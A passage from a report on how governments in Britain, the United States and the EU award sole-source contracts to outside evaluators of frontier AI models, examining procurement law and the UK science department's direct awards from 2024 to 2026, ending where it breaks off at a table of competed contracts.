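# Sole-source awards to frontier AI model evaluators

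## What competition rules require, and who can test frontier models

A sole-source award is a government contract given to one supplier without inviting others to bid. The term in British and European notices is "direct award". Procurement law in Britain, the United States and the European Union allows these awards only as exceptions, in listed cases. Two of those cases matter most when a government wants an outside organization to test a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. One is when only one supplier can meet the need, and the other is when the need is too urgent for the normal time limits of competition.

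Governments want these tests because a developer's own word is not much to go on when the worry is that a model could help someone make a pathogen or break into a power company's network. Some of the testing they do themselves. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes a team, built up since November 2023, that ranks among the largest of its kind in the world. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It had finished more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. (The newest notice from NIST uses a longer name for the center, one that begins "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards".)

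Governments hire outside organizations for the testing they don't do themselves. Few organizations can do this work, so a call for bids may draw one reply or none. This is partly because the work requires people with rare skills and long preparation. It is also because of choices that buyers and developers make about who may see a model, who gets a security clearance and who keeps the test questions afterwards. When an official writes that nobody else can do the job, the reason may be the work itself or those choices.

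### What the money buys

A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous: act for long stretches without human help (autonomy), attack computer systems, or assist with biological and chemical weapons. Much of the work is done before the model answers any questions.

The evaluator first writes tasks. In cybersecurity, a task might be a small simulated company network with a hidden weakness for the model to find and exploit. In biology, it might be a question that textbooks don't cover, such as why a virus culture failed. In autonomy, it is typically a programming or research job that would take a skilled person hours. The tasks have to stay unpublished because models learn from text on the internet and could recall a published answer instead of working it out.

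An evaluator also needs an expert human baseline, because a score of 40 percent means little until someone knows what a professional would get. Establishing one is expensive, since the evaluator must pay professionals to attempt the same tasks and record how well they did and how long they took. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published HCAST, a suite of 189 software, machine-learning and cyber tasks, which it calibrated with 563 attempts by skilled people, totaling more than 1,500 hours of work. The same year SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and its partners published the Virology Capabilities Test. Expert virologists with internet access averaged about 22 percent on questions chosen to match their own specialties, so 40 percent would be an alarmingly high score for a model.

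A hacking task is easy to grade because the model either retrieved the secret file or did not. Grading a laboratory protocol is harder and requires a biologist with a marking scheme, and preferably a second biologist to check the first. The evaluator also needs computers on which an AI agent can run code for hours, software that gives the agent tools and logs every step, and enough isolation to prevent a model instructed to attack systems from reaching any outside the test environment.

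Testing a frontier model also takes skill in drawing out its full ability, and that skill accounts for a good part of the difference between an experienced evaluator and a competent software contractor. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of this research, pointed out in a call for proposals that fine-tuning, prompts, tools and the software around a model all change its performance after the main training is over, which makes any one result hard to interpret. An evaluator who gives a model a bare prompt may conclude that it cannot do something that a patient attacker would get it to do within a week.

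Finally the evaluator runs the tasks on the model, ideally before the public can use it. That last step depends on the developer.

Buyers want outside assessors for different purposes, which call for somewhat different suppliers. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of leading developers, says assessors may confirm a developer's claims, add methods independent of the developer's own, or supply expertise. For example, a supplier needs access and good judgment to check a developer's cyber results, but needs virologists to fill a gap in virology expertise.

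The Frontier Model Forum also concedes that the field has no technical standards yet and that assessors design their tests differently, so their results are hard to compare. A procurement officer buying an evaluation therefore can't cite a standard and let anyone who meets it bid, as they could when buying steel. They have to describe the work from scratch, and the nearest description available is often the method of an evaluator who has already done it.

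Common guidance has begun to appear. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) issued a best-practice document for third-party evaluators. The Network has ten members, including Britain, the United States and the European Union. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) reported that the Network finished the document around the time of a gathering in Seoul, where the institute also showed its new Engineering Playbook. Documents like these give newcomers a starting point, but buyers still cannot cite them in a tender as they would cite a standard for steel.

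### What makes an evaluator qualified

An organization is qualified to run a particular capability evaluation if it has the tasks, experts, security and model access that the evaluation needs. A group with excellent virologists may be unable to run a cyber evaluation, so a buyer who asks for biology and cyber evaluations in one contract limits the field to organizations that can do both.

A private bank of tasks takes the longest to build. The evaluator has to write the tasks, try them on people, throw out the broken ones and keep the rest secret. It has to keep repeating this work because models improve until an old test no longer distinguishes them. A newcomer cannot do this in the weeks between a model's completion and its release. But a buyer can pay for the tasks once and give them to whoever wins the next contract, provided the first contract lets it keep the rights to them.

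Experts are scarce in another way, since a virologist needs many years of training and few virologists planned a career in testing AI models. But they change jobs and take consulting work, so a firm without virologists can hire some within months. A team that has tested several generations of models together is harder to assemble, and even established teams are stretched, so a fully qualified evaluator may be too busy to take on a test in a given month. Attendees at a discussion summarized by the UK AI Security Institute observed that evaluators have limited money, people and time and must choose what to measure.

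Secure handling covers the tasks, the answer keys, the model and the results. In a bad case, the results amount to a list of dangerous things the model can do. The same discussion described a tension between being open about methods and avoiding helping others reproduce a worrying capability. This secrecy protects the public, but it also keeps potential competitors from learning how the work is done.

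Some evaluations also need security clearances. Edwards reports that CAISI's agreements with developers provide for testing in classified settings. An American company cannot apply for a facility clearance by itself because an agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor it. A clearance can take a long time, but the buyer controls when to start and whom to sponsor. The buyer can also let a contractor's cleared staff work in the buyer's secure rooms, so the contractor doesn't have to build any.

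Developers decide who gets access to their models. In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let government evaluators assess models before release and test them again after deployment. Developers often provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so that evaluators can see capabilities the safeguards would hide. Outside evaluators are in a weaker position than a government center. Open Philanthropy wrote that third-party evaluators already face significant access constraints. If one evaluator has a standing arrangement with a developer and another has none, the second looks unqualified on paper, even though a letter from the developer would fix that in a day.

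Access matters less for open-weight models. Anyone can download them, so a firm can evaluate one without needing permission, and more firms could bid for the work. According to NIST, CAISI evaluated one such model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026. CAISI also has a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit, to develop ways of evaluating AI systems while keeping data confidential. If that research succeeds, developers may have less reason to restrict access to a few trusted evaluators.

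Of the things an evaluator needs, only a tested private task bank and a practiced team take years to build regardless of what others do, and a buyer can own a task bank and lend it to evaluators. Model access and clearances depend on someone else's approval, and computing power can be bought. A government that finds only one qualified evaluator may want to ask which of these the others lack.

### The suppliers, field by field

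The better-known outside evaluators specialize.

- In autonomy, METR measures how long a job AI agents can finish on their own, and Apollo Research, in London, tests whether models deceive the people who oversee them.
- In cyber, Irregular, a company that traded as Pattern Labs until 2025, builds simulated attacks and tests models for developers and governments.
- In biology and chemistry, SecureBio writes virology and biosecurity tests. RAND, a research organization that also runs federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs, privately run bodies with a long-term government sponsor), studies what models add to biological risk. Anthropic, in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, also names Deloitte and Signature Science among the builders of its biology tests.

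Of the last two names, Deloitte is a consultancy and Signature Science is a government contractor. Neither began as an AI laboratory. Their presence suggests that, at least in biology, a firm with the right scientists can enter this market when a developer gives it work and access.

Several of the specialists have started to organize. The launch program of the AI Evaluator Forum listed speakers from METR, SecureBio and RAND, and from two newer organizations: Transluce, which builds tools for examining how models behave, and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). The organizers promised to release a standard for independent evaluations at the event. The speaker list is not a complete list of evaluators, and being on it does not show that an organization could take on a particular contract at short notice.

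Larger commercial firms are interested too. Scale AI, which became known for selling training data to developers, announced an agreement to act as an independent evaluator for CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute. It argued that governments would otherwise have to build their own testing infrastructure, which would be expensive and slow. Scale has an obvious interest in that argument, and Britain built a large in-house team anyway. Buyers also have to check for what procurement officers call an organizational conflict of interest, which is other business or privileged information that could bias a contractor's work or give it an unfair advantage. Meta, which develops frontier models itself, took a 49 percent stake in Scale in June 2025, so Scale could be the wrong choice to test models from Meta's rivals even if it has all the skills.

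### Why governments compete contracts, and what obliges them to

The Congressional Research Service's *Noncompetitive Federal Contract Awards* (2026) traces American legislation on competition in contracting to 1809 and gives the usual reasons for it. Competition lowers prices, raises quality, and gives suppliers a reason to innovate, while turnover among contractors limits the growth of costs. It also lets the public see that contracts are awarded on merit rather than favoritism. For AI evaluation, innovation may matter more than price, because the methods are new, nobody knows which are best, and a government that always hires the same evaluator sees only that evaluator's method.

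Competition also takes time. A Government Accountability Office study cited by the Congressional Research Service found that, between fiscal years 2019 and 2022, the Defense Department took an average of 31 days from solicitation to award for competitive contracts overall and 322 days for high-value ones. A contract for one round of model testing is small by defense standards, so a competition for it need not take most of a year.

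In the United States, the Competition in Contracting Act of 1984 requires agencies to obtain "full and open competition", which means that all responsible sources may bid. A responsible source must have the necessary organization, experience, technical skills, equipment and facilities, "or the ability to obtain" them. A security company with a credible plan to hire virologists is therefore not excluded just for lacking them when it bids.

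The Act allows seven exceptions, including urgency and the availability of only one source. A third exception could also apply to evaluators, because it lets an agency pick a particular source to maintain an essential research capability at a nonprofit or an FFRDC. For most exceptions, an official must write a justification explaining why the agency is not competing the contract, and normally publish it.

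Agencies use these exceptions often. In fiscal year 2025 they committed about $793 billion to contracts and awarded almost $278 billion of it, or 35 percent, without full and open competition. That share has stayed between 31 and 38 percent since 2015. The only-one-source ground accounted for more than $199 billion, or 73.2 percent of the money awarded under the seven exceptions. Because agencies invoke this ground so routinely, its use for a model evaluator is a reason to examine the stated justification with some care, but not to assume misconduct.

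The full-and-open rule does not cover small purchases under simplified procedures, which follow lighter rules, or other transaction agreements, a flexible alternative to procurement contracts that falls outside the Act altogether. Under the *FAR Overhaul*, the current rewrite of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), an agency can meet the competition requirement for research by issuing a general call for proposals and having scientists review them. Much evaluation is close enough to research that agencies could use this method.

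The Public Contracts Regulations 2015, which put European rules into British law, governed public procurement in Britain until the Procurement Act 2023 took effect on February 24, 2025. Procurements that began earlier stay under the old regulations, according to Lexis+'s *Practical guidance on direct awards under the Procurement Act 2023*, so two evaluators who signed contracts the same summer may have won them under different laws. DLA Piper (2024) found that the Act's grounds for direct award mostly reflect those in regulation 32 of the 2015 Regulations.

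The British government's March 2026 *Guidance* on direct award calls competitive tendering the default. The Act mainly adds a publicity requirement. Before nearly every direct award, a buyer must publish a transparency notice naming the supplier and the reason, which was optional under the old law. Rivals can then find out about the award and may have a chance to object. The Act also forbids discrimination against suppliers from countries with which Britain has procurement treaties, so a British buyer cannot count only British evaluators when it decides how many there are.

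In European Union law, the duty comes from the treaties, which require equal treatment and open markets among the member states. Directive 2014/24/EU sets out the duty for national and local authorities. The European Commission and the other EU institutions follow the Financial Regulation of 2024 for their own purchases, which therefore governs a Commission contract for AI testing. Britain, the United States and the EU all belong to the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Government Procurement, whose article on limited tendering contains both grounds in wording very close to the EU's.

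### The two grounds side by side

| Rules | Whom they bind | Only one source | Urgency |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States: Competition in Contracting Act | Civilian agencies | 41 U.S.C. 3304(a)(1); FAR 6.103-1 (formerly 6.302-1) | 41 U.S.C. 3304(a)(2); FAR 6.103-2 (formerly 6.302-2) |
| United States: same Act | Defense Department, NASA, Coast Guard | 10 U.S.C. 3204(a)(1); same FAR provision | 10 U.S.C. 3204(a)(2); same FAR provision |
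| Britain: Procurement Act 2023 | Procurements begun from February 24, 2025 | Section 41 and Schedule 5, paragraphs 4–6 | Section 41 and Schedule 5, paragraphs 13–14 |
| Britain: Public Contracts Regulations 2015 | Procurements begun earlier | Regulation 32(2)(b) | Regulation 32(2)(c) |
| EU: Directive 2014/24/EU | Authorities in member states | Article 32(2)(b) | Article 32(2)(c) |
| EU: Financial Regulation (2024/2509) | The Commission and other EU institutions | Annex I, point 11.1(b) | Annex I, point 11.1(c) |

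Freshfields' *The Procurement Act 2023* lists the British grounds for sole-source awards by paragraph number. Paragraph 6, which covers an absence of competition for technical reasons, fits an evaluator best. Paragraphs 4 and 5 cover works of art and exclusive rights.

The U.S. government is partway through rewriting the FAR, and the codified *Part 6* still has the old numbering. According to Thompson Hine, the rewritten text moves the seven exceptions from 6.302-1 through 6.302-7 to 6.103-1 through 6.103-7. The law firm Wiley reports in *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026) that virtually all agencies have adopted the new text by temporary deviation. The formal rule for Part 6 is taking longer. Schwabe's *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Enters Phase Two* gives June 23, 2026, as the proposal's publication date, with about a month for comments. On November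 9, a White House budget official said that the overhaul was still "in the middle of being completed", as MeriTalk's *OMB Pursues Major Overhaul of Federal Purchasing Rules, Government Systems* (2026) reports. The rewrite does not alter the statute, so an official who cited 6.302-1 in 2024 and 6.103-1 in 2026 relied on the same authority.

The systems word their urgency rules differently, but they agree that a buyer cannot rely on an emergency caused by its own delay. The British *Guidance* excludes cases where the buyer left itself too little time, and the American text does not accept poor planning as a justification.

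### Few suppliers and one supplier

The only-one-source ground is narrower than its everyday use suggests. Under American, British and European rules, it is not enough that few suppliers can do the work. The American rule for civilian agencies requires that the service be available from "only one responsible source" and that no other type of service will meet the need. The British rule requires that only a particular supplier can meet the need, with no reasonable alternative. The European rules also require that the buyer has not caused the lack of competition by artificially narrowing its requirements.

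If a civilian agency wants a frontier model tested for autonomy and three organizations could do it, the agency ordinarily has to let them compete for the work. It may set demanding requirements and expect only those three to respond, but it must also let a fourth organization it had not heard of compete.

The *FAR Overhaul* text also lets the Defense Department, NASA and the Coast Guard forgo full competition when "only a limited number of responsible sources" can satisfy the need. They must still solicit offers from as many sources as is practicable, so if three evaluators could do the work, they would normally invite all three. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so it cannot use this broader exception. The Pentagon may therefore be able to lawfully buy a test without full competition even when Commerce could not buy the same test from the same evaluator that way.

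The limited reform under way would move away from restricted lists. The FAR's part on research contracting has long favored a limited pool of established sources. In September 2026 the FAR Council proposed to delete that preference as unnecessary and possibly at odds with full and open competition, according to ExecutiveGov's *FAR Council Seeks Comments on FAR Parts 16, 17, 35 Overhaul* (2026).

Whether only one supplier qualifies depends almost entirely on how the buyer describes its need. Several evaluators could provide "a test of whether this model can carry out a week of machine-learning research unaided", but only one could provide "a run of this evaluator's task suite on this model". Buyers can have good reasons for the narrower description. If an evaluator has measured every major model since 2023 on the same tasks, a new supplier's figures will not be comparable with the old ones,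 and the trend may be what the government most wants to see. The way to address this is to ask whether another supplier could use the same tasks. British guidance makes a similar point about exclusive rights: other suppliers can often negotiate a license from the holder, and sometimes the buyer can obtain one for the project. Before concluding that only one supplier is possible, a buyer of evaluations would therefore ask METR, for example, whether another contractor might run its tasks, and ask the developer whether it would give that contractor access to the model.

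A competition among three evaluators has drawbacks, but it can be simple. Small nonprofits have few people to spare for writing bids, two of the three will have wasted their effort, and developers will not delay a model's release for the bidding. The British *Guidance* suggests that buyers consider an informal competition even where urgency would justify a direct award. It describes, for example, sending a straightforward requirement to several suppliers and asking how they would meet it and at what price. With three known evaluators, the buyer would only need to send three emails and set a deadline.

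## Britain's direct awards to evaluators, 2024 to 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which handles its procurement. Between January and April 2024, DSIT published five direct awards for evaluation work.

The first award went to Trail of Bits, a New York security company, under the title *AI Safety Guardrails Evaluation* (2024). Three days later DSIT (2024) announced a contract with FutureHouse, a San Francisco laboratory that builds AI for scientific research. It was for "tool-enabled bio evals", which test what a model can do in biology when it has software tools. Gryphon Scientific, a Maryland biosecurity consultancy, was the supplier in DSIT's *Analysis and Research to support the UK AISI's AI Safety Programmes* (2024), and Pattern Labs, now Irregular, was the supplier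 in DSIT's *Cyber, Safeguarding and Advisory Work* (2024). The only British supplier was Turing Innovations, the Alan Turing Institute's trading company. It provided red teaming, in which people attack a model to see where it fails, under the title *Assisted Model Security Red Teaming with Human Experts*.

| Supplier | Contract date in the notice | Value before tax | Service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trail of Bits | January 1, 2024 | £255,600 | Evaluation of AI safety guardrails |
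| FutureHouse | January 18, 2024 | £235,084 | Tool-enabled biology evaluations |
| Gryphon Scientific | January 23, 2024 | £267,618 | Analysis and research for the institute's safety programs |
| Pattern Labs | February 9, 2024 | £195,434 | Cyber evaluation, safeguarding analysis and advice |
| Turing Innovations | March 12, 2024 | £160,750 | Model security red teaming with human experts |

The five contracts total about £1.11 million. DSIT gave nearly the same explanation for each, that the services "can only be supplied by" the firm "owing to technical reasons".

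DSIT had already used the sentence in September 2023, when the institute was still a government taskforce. It appears in *AI Safety Research Services*, a notice of a £487,325 contract with Faculty, a London AI company, and in *Impact Assessment of Global Proliferation of AI Cyber Capabilities on National Security* (2023), for a £406,100 contract with Trail of Bits.

The institute made other direct awards that winter, including one larger than any of the five. DSIT hired Faculty again for £1,054,475, nearly as much as the other five contracts combined, for three months of work that included spear-phishing and jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safeguards) (DSIT, 2024). It also paid £220,000 to Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies, to find participants for a human uplift study, which measures how much better people do at a task with a model's help (DSIT, 2024).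 Contracts Finder (2024), a government website for contract notices, also lists a direct award of £289,800 for automated biology benchmarks. That makes at least eight direct awards in about six weeks, worth some £2.6 million at their original prices.

### The reasons and the legal test

DSIT cited Regulation 32(2)(b)(ii) of *The Public Contracts Regulations 2015*, which allows a direct award when only one supplier can meet the requirement because "competition is absent for technical reasons". Like the European rule it came from, this ground applies only if there is no reasonable alternative and the buyer has not artificially narrowed its requirement.

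A full justification would therefore state that only one firm can do the work, name the technical cause, and explain why no alternative would work and why the requirement is no narrower than necessary. In its sentence, DSIT says that only one firm can do the work and that the cause is technical, but it doesn't name the cause or address the last two points.

The government's current *Guidance* gives an example of a technical cause, in which only one supplier has the know-how or tools to modify bespoke equipment. FutureHouse might similarly have already built software connecting a language model to the biology databases the institute cared about, which a second team might have needed a year to match. One more sentence of that kind would have shown competitors what they had to match, but they could not even tell what the work was. Apart from the title, DSIT described the Trail of Bits job only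 as "AI Research".

DSIT's other purchases help in judging whether the claim was true. In September 2023 it stated that only Trail of Bits could carry out a contract to develop evaluations of cyber capabilities. In February 2024 it stated that only Pattern Labs could supply "Cyber Evaluation, Safeguarding Analysis and Advisory work". Both statements could be true if the jobs were different enough, for example if Trail of Bits was writing tasks for one kind of attack while Pattern Labs advised on how to secure a model against theft. But if the two firms could have done each other's work, neither was the only possible supplier, and the published descriptions are too short to rule that out.

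Biology is a better test of whether competition was possible, because the institute later invited other firms to bid. In January it had bought automated biology benchmarks directly. In *AI Safety Institute* (2024), a notice about benchmarking language models in biology, DSIT reported that it had since run a tender for automated tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It used a dynamic purchasing system, an electronic list that suppliers can join at any time and from which a buyer invites bids. The later job was probably broader, because it was meant to cover the full range of relevant capabilities, and more firms may have entered the field in the meantime. Still, the institute put this sort of work out to tender within the same year, which makes it harder to believe that competition was technically impossible in January.

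The notices also give inconsistent legal grounds. In all five, DSIT picked "The procurement falls outside the scope of application of the regulations" as its ground for awarding the contract without a call for competition. Directly underneath, it cited Regulation 32, which provides an exception that a buyer needs only when the Regulations apply.

DSIT's notices did not argue that the contracts fell outside the 2015 Regulations, although that would explain the choice. The Regulations covered research and development services only where the buyer kept the benefits for its own use and paid the whole cost, and DSIT filed all five contracts under the code for research and development. An institute that meant to share its tests with other governments might have argued that the benefits were not for its use alone. If that argument had been right, DSIT would not have needed to claim that only one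 firm could do the work.

A clerical slip seems more likely. The form also has a box for services that only one supplier can provide, which DSIT ticked in a 2025 notice discussed below. The 2024 notices contain other slips. DSIT described itself as a "Regional or local authority" in the Trail of Bits notice, and gave the FutureHouse notice the title "235084", which is the price. It recorded Pattern Labs as a small or medium-sized business on one government website but not on the other. For the September 2023 contract with Trail of Bits, even the procedure is uncertain. DSIT (2023) listed the contract on Contracts Finder as a purchase from an existing framework, a list of suppliers chosen in advance, but on Find a Tender, the main procurement website, DSIT claimed the only-one-source ground for the same £406,100.

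These errors matter because the notices were a competitor's only source of information, and it saw them late. DSIT published the Trail of Bits notice two weeks after the date of the contract, and each of the next three on the day of its contract. Most of the work was to last only two or three months. Four of the five notices also name DSIT itself as the body that reviews complaints. Only the Turing Innovations notice names the High Court, where a competitor could have challenged the award.

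DSIT has a fair defense. The institute was about two months old in January 2024 and had to start testing models with whatever expertise it could hire. The contracts were small, and tendering each one separately would have taken staff time that a new body did not have. Four of the five suppliers were American, so the institute had evidently looked beyond the firms it knew in London. Explaining too precisely why it needed a firm might also have shown outsiders what it could not yet test. Regulation 84 required buyers to keep a written report on each contract, including the circumstances that justified skipping competition, so the files may well contain fuller reasons than the notices.

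The defense explains why DSIT was in a hurry better than it explains why only one firm could do each job. Being new and busy is not a technical reason, and a reason kept in a private file doesn't help a competitor decide whether to object. DSIT could also have used a quicker kind of competition. Trail of Bits' first contract, which DSIT (2023) signed in July 2023 for £164,700, is recorded as a framework purchase too, so the taskforce apparently knew of routes between a full tender and no competition.

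### How the contracts grew

Three of the five contracts grew by 50% within about two months. On April 8, DSIT (2024) amended the Pattern Labs entry on Contracts Finder to change the end date and raise the value from £195,434 to £293,151. The next day, DSIT (2024) recorded an increase for Turing Innovations from £107,166.82 to £160,750.23. In March, DSIT had raised Gryphon Scientific's contract from $334,523 to $501,785 and extended it by four weeks (*Variation to "Analysis and Research to support the UK AISI's AI Safety Programmes"*, 2024). In pounds, this increase was slightly under 50% because the exchange rate had moved.

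With these increases the five contracts went from about £1.06 million to £1.34 million, without any new competition. (The table above gives Turing Innovations' price after its increase, because DSIT did not publish the contract on Find a Tender until then.)

The 50 percent figure is familiar from Regulation 72 of *The Public Contracts Regulations 2015*, which governs changes to a running contract. As first made, the regulation allowed several kinds of change without a new procurement and capped two of them at 50 percent of the original price. One covers additional services that have become necessary, when changing the contractor is impractical for economic or technical reasons and, since an amendment in 2016, would also cause serious inconvenience or duplicate costs. The other covers circumstances that a diligent buyer could not have foreseen, if the overall nature of the contract stays the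 same.

Other changes have no such cap. A buyer can rely on a clause in the original contract that clearly provides for an extension, or argue that the change is not "substantial". A change is substantial if, for example, it considerably extends the scope of the contract or would have attracted other bidders if included from the start. A separate rule covers very small changes, which for services means those under 10 percent.

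DSIT did not name the provision it used for Pattern Labs. The increase of exactly 50 percent suggests that someone had the cap in mind and spent up to it. A more ordinary explanation is that eight weeks of work was extended by four at the same rate. The amended contract ran from February 1 to April 25, exactly twelve weeks, and Gryphon Scientific's contract was also extended by four weeks. Either way, the institute wanted more of the same work soon after it began, and a diligent buyer might have foreseen that.

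If DSIT relied on one of the two capped grounds, it had to publish a formal notice of modification. The change to Pattern Labs' contract appears as an edit to an existing entry, and the change to Gryphon Scientific's appears as a "corrigendum", a form meant for corrections. If DSIT relied on a clause in the contract, it didn't have to publish a notice of modification, but the original notices contain no mention of an option to extend, and all five have "Options: No".

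The cap also allows a contract's price to rise by more than 50 percent in total. Crown Commercial Service's *Guidance on Amendments to Contracts During Their Term* (2016) explains that the limit applies to each change separately and is always measured against the original price, provided that the buyer is not trying to get around the rules. A £200,000 contract could therefore rise to £300,000 and then £400,000 if each increase had its own justification. The courts can declare a contract ineffective if a change broke the rules, but they have rarely had to decide what the rules mean. After a 2023 High Court case about a county council's waste contract, the law firm CMS observed that British courts had given Regulation 72 very little consideration.

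Turing Innovations' increase was the only one that took a contract over the threshold for publication on Find a Tender. DSIT had listed the contract only on Contracts Finder because its first price was below that threshold. After the variation, DSIT published a Find a Tender notice "for transparency", in which it explained that only Turing Innovations could supply the service. By then, DSIT had been buying the service for weeks. There is no sign that DSIT planned this, but a contract that starts below the threshold is not subject to the stricter rules when competition would be easiest to arrange, and the supplier is already at work by the time the contract passes the threshold.

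Some suppliers grew through new contracts instead. Trail of Bits had three in six months, worth £826,400 in all. Prolific's business grew faster. A year after Prolific's £220,000 direct award, Contracts Finder (2025) recorded a £1 million contract for study participants under a two-stage competition, and DSIT's *PRJ_4673 Platform and Recruitment Support* (2025) shows that Prolific won it. Stotles, a website that collects public tenders, lists a further £5 million for Prolific, apparently for a contract that DSIT bought through a framework in 2025. Prolific's win in an open competition is some evidence that it was the right choice for the direct award, but the evidence is weaker because Prolific had already spent a year learning how the institute runs its studies.

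### Schedule 5 and the transparency notice

Schedule 5 of the Procurement Act 2023 lists 13 justifications for a direct award, according to Wisdom's *Procurement Act 2023*, a review by the law firm Burges Salmon of the first seven months of notices under the Act. Paragraph 6 of the schedule replaced Regulation 32(2)(b)(ii).

Two other justifications could suit evaluators. The first covers prototypes and novel services that a supplier develops at the buyer's request, which could include a new set of tests for a capability nobody has measured. It is limited to early development, so a buyer couldn't use it to have the finished tests run on every new model. A buyer can also use it honestly, by saying that the work is new, without having to claim that nobody else could do it.

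The second covers repeat work, but a buyer can use it only if it awarded the first contract by competition. *Using your procurement as an enabler for future direct awards*, a government discussion paper, describes how the buyer may then award similar contracts to the same supplier for up to five years. The 2015 Regulations had a comparable rule with a three-year limit. DSIT had first hired Trail of Bits without competition, so it could not use that rule to rehire the firm in January 2024 and had to claim again that no other firm was suitable. A buyer that competes its first evaluation contract and states in the tender that more may follow can buy more easily for several years.

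A competitor can use the transparency notice to challenge a direct award. Under the *Guidance*, the buyer must state in the notice both the ground for the award and why the award is justified, so "single supplier, technical reasons" gives only the ground. The competitor can write to the buyer to say that it has the staff and the tasks to do the work. It can also go to court within 30 days of when it knew or ought to have known about the award.

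A second notice, the contract award notice, starts a standstill of eight working days in most cases, during which the buyer may not sign the contract. If a competitor brings a claim and notifies the buyer within the standstill, the buyer may not sign until the court decides the claim or lifts the block. Once the contract is signed, a court will usually award money at most.

All this is more useful when the buyer gives a specific reason. Suppose DSIT announced that it was hiring a firm because only that firm had a simulated power-grid network for models to attack. A competitor with a similar network could object straight away, and one without a network could ask whether DSIT had tried to license the firm's. If DSIT wrote only "technical reasons", both would have to guess what it meant, and a small evaluator that hopes to work for the institute is unlikely to sue it without knowing the reason.

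Wisdom found the same weakness across the public sector. Buyers had published 1,954 transparency notices by September 26, 2025, about a fifth of all advertised procurements, and many stated the ground for a direct award without explaining why it applied. She wondered whether such notices would survive a challenge, since the Court of Justice of the European Union and the Court of Appeal had both set high standards for voluntary notices.

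### Three later awards

DSIT's next award to a specialist in AI risk for the institute's work resembled the earlier ones. In October 2025, it hired SaferAI, a Paris organization, for £63,543 to review the institute's methods of risk assessment. The whole explanation in DSIT's *Justification* (2025) is "absence of competition for technical reason". DSIT ticked the correct box this time, but it used the old form without explaining why, although the new Act had been in force for seven months. Wisdom's review noted that the overlap between the two sets of rules was still confusing buyers.

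The complaint about SaferAI is minor, however, because DSIT did not have to publish a transparency notice for the contract. Wisdom gives £139,688 as the lowest threshold at which the Act's duties apply, and the contract was worth less than half that.

DSIT gave a far better explanation for its award to Mila, the Quebec research institute founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The £720,000 contract was for producing the *International AI Safety Report*, a research survey that Bengio chairs and whose secretariat Mila hosts, rather than for an evaluation. In its notice, *International Resource* (2025), DSIT wrote that ministers had appointed Bengio directly, that the report's writers had to answer to him, and that hiring them through his own organization created that link. It added that Mila has the largest concentration of academic researchers in deep learning.

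The first reason depends on the British government's own decision, since Mila became the natural supplier when ministers chose its founder as chair. Writers can also answer to a chair who doesn't employ them, as happens on many official inquiries, so a university or a publisher might have handled the hiring and payments. The second reason shows that Mila is very good, but not that it was the only organisation able to do the work. DSIT also ticked the box for additional or repeat services but did not explain why a different supplier's work would have been incompatible. These points don't make the award improper, but a competitor could have written to DSIT in April 2025 with a real objection.

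DSIT published the transparency notice on April 23 and the award notice, in *International Resource* (2025), on May 19, with a standstill period until May 29. A competitor that saw the transparency notice therefore had its full 30 days to bring a claim before DSIT could sign the contract.

The largest award came in January 2026, when DSIT gave the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, £10.5 million over four years to set up a Centre for AI Measurement. That is more than nine times the total of the five contracts in the table, but the explanation for it is hardly longer than the explanations for those contracts. In *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), DSIT justified the award by "the absence of competition for technical reasons and the lack of reasonable alternatives". This repeats the legal test without adding any facts, and DSIT mistakenly attributed the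 test to Schedule 5 of the Procurement Regulations 2024 instead of Schedule 5 of the Act.

There may well be a good reason for the direct award, since a national measurement institute has equipment, independence and international standing that a university group would struggle to match. But the contract also covers research on evaluation methods, support for industry and knowledge sharing, all of which universities do. DSIT could have explained why it wanted all this work in one contract, or split it up and invited bids for some of it.

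Competitors had little time to respond before DSIT signed the contract. On January 7, DSIT published the transparency notice at 10:39 a.m. and the award notice, in *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), at 11:10 a.m. The rules allow a buyer to publish the second notice at any point after the first. The standstill ended on January 16, and DSIT signed on January 21, according to DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026). Competitors had until about February 6 to bring a claim, more than two weeks after the signing. The work was not due to start until April 1, so DSIT could have waited the full 30 days for claims without delaying it.

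### Awards in 2026

No direct award for a capability evaluation like those of 2024 has come to light so far in 2026. The closest is a short-term contract with Avella Security, a British company that provides the institute with security and program support but does not test models. DSIT (2026) justified it by the need for "immediate continuity of delivery". It published the transparency notice on June 16 and the award notice on June 22.

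DSIT had made an earlier direct award to Avella in October 2025, worth £98,736 for three months of work that included passing on Avella's cyber security expertise to a permanent member of staff (DSIT, 2025). A later notice, which Stotles reproduces as *Service of a cyber security expert*, appears to concern the same contract, now worth £164,560. In that notice, the buyer admitted that it was publishing the transparency notice retrospectively because of an "administrative oversight". A notice published after the award, when work is already under way, comes too late for competitors to block the award.

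The absence of new direct awards for testing probably reflects a change in how the institute buys. In 2025 it put a £5 million DSIT contract for research and evaluations out to competition, and it has used purchasing lists more. In January 2026, for example, Contracts Finder (2026) recorded a £348,959 contract, bought through a dynamic purchasing system, for ways to monitor the risks of AI in critical infrastructure. Stotles' *CNI Monitoring* lists RAND Europe as the supplier. The institute has also had more than two years to build up its own staff and needs outside firms less for the basic work. Some contracts may never appear in public, because the Act lets buyers withhold information on national security grounds.

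## What happened when Britain and the United States invited bids

DSIT justified its direct awards of early 2024 by stating that only one firm could do each job. Later that year it began inviting bids for similar work, and NIST did the same in 2025. The number of bids is public for five of these competitions, each of which drew at least two.

| Work | Buyer and date | Who could bid | Bids | Winner | Value |
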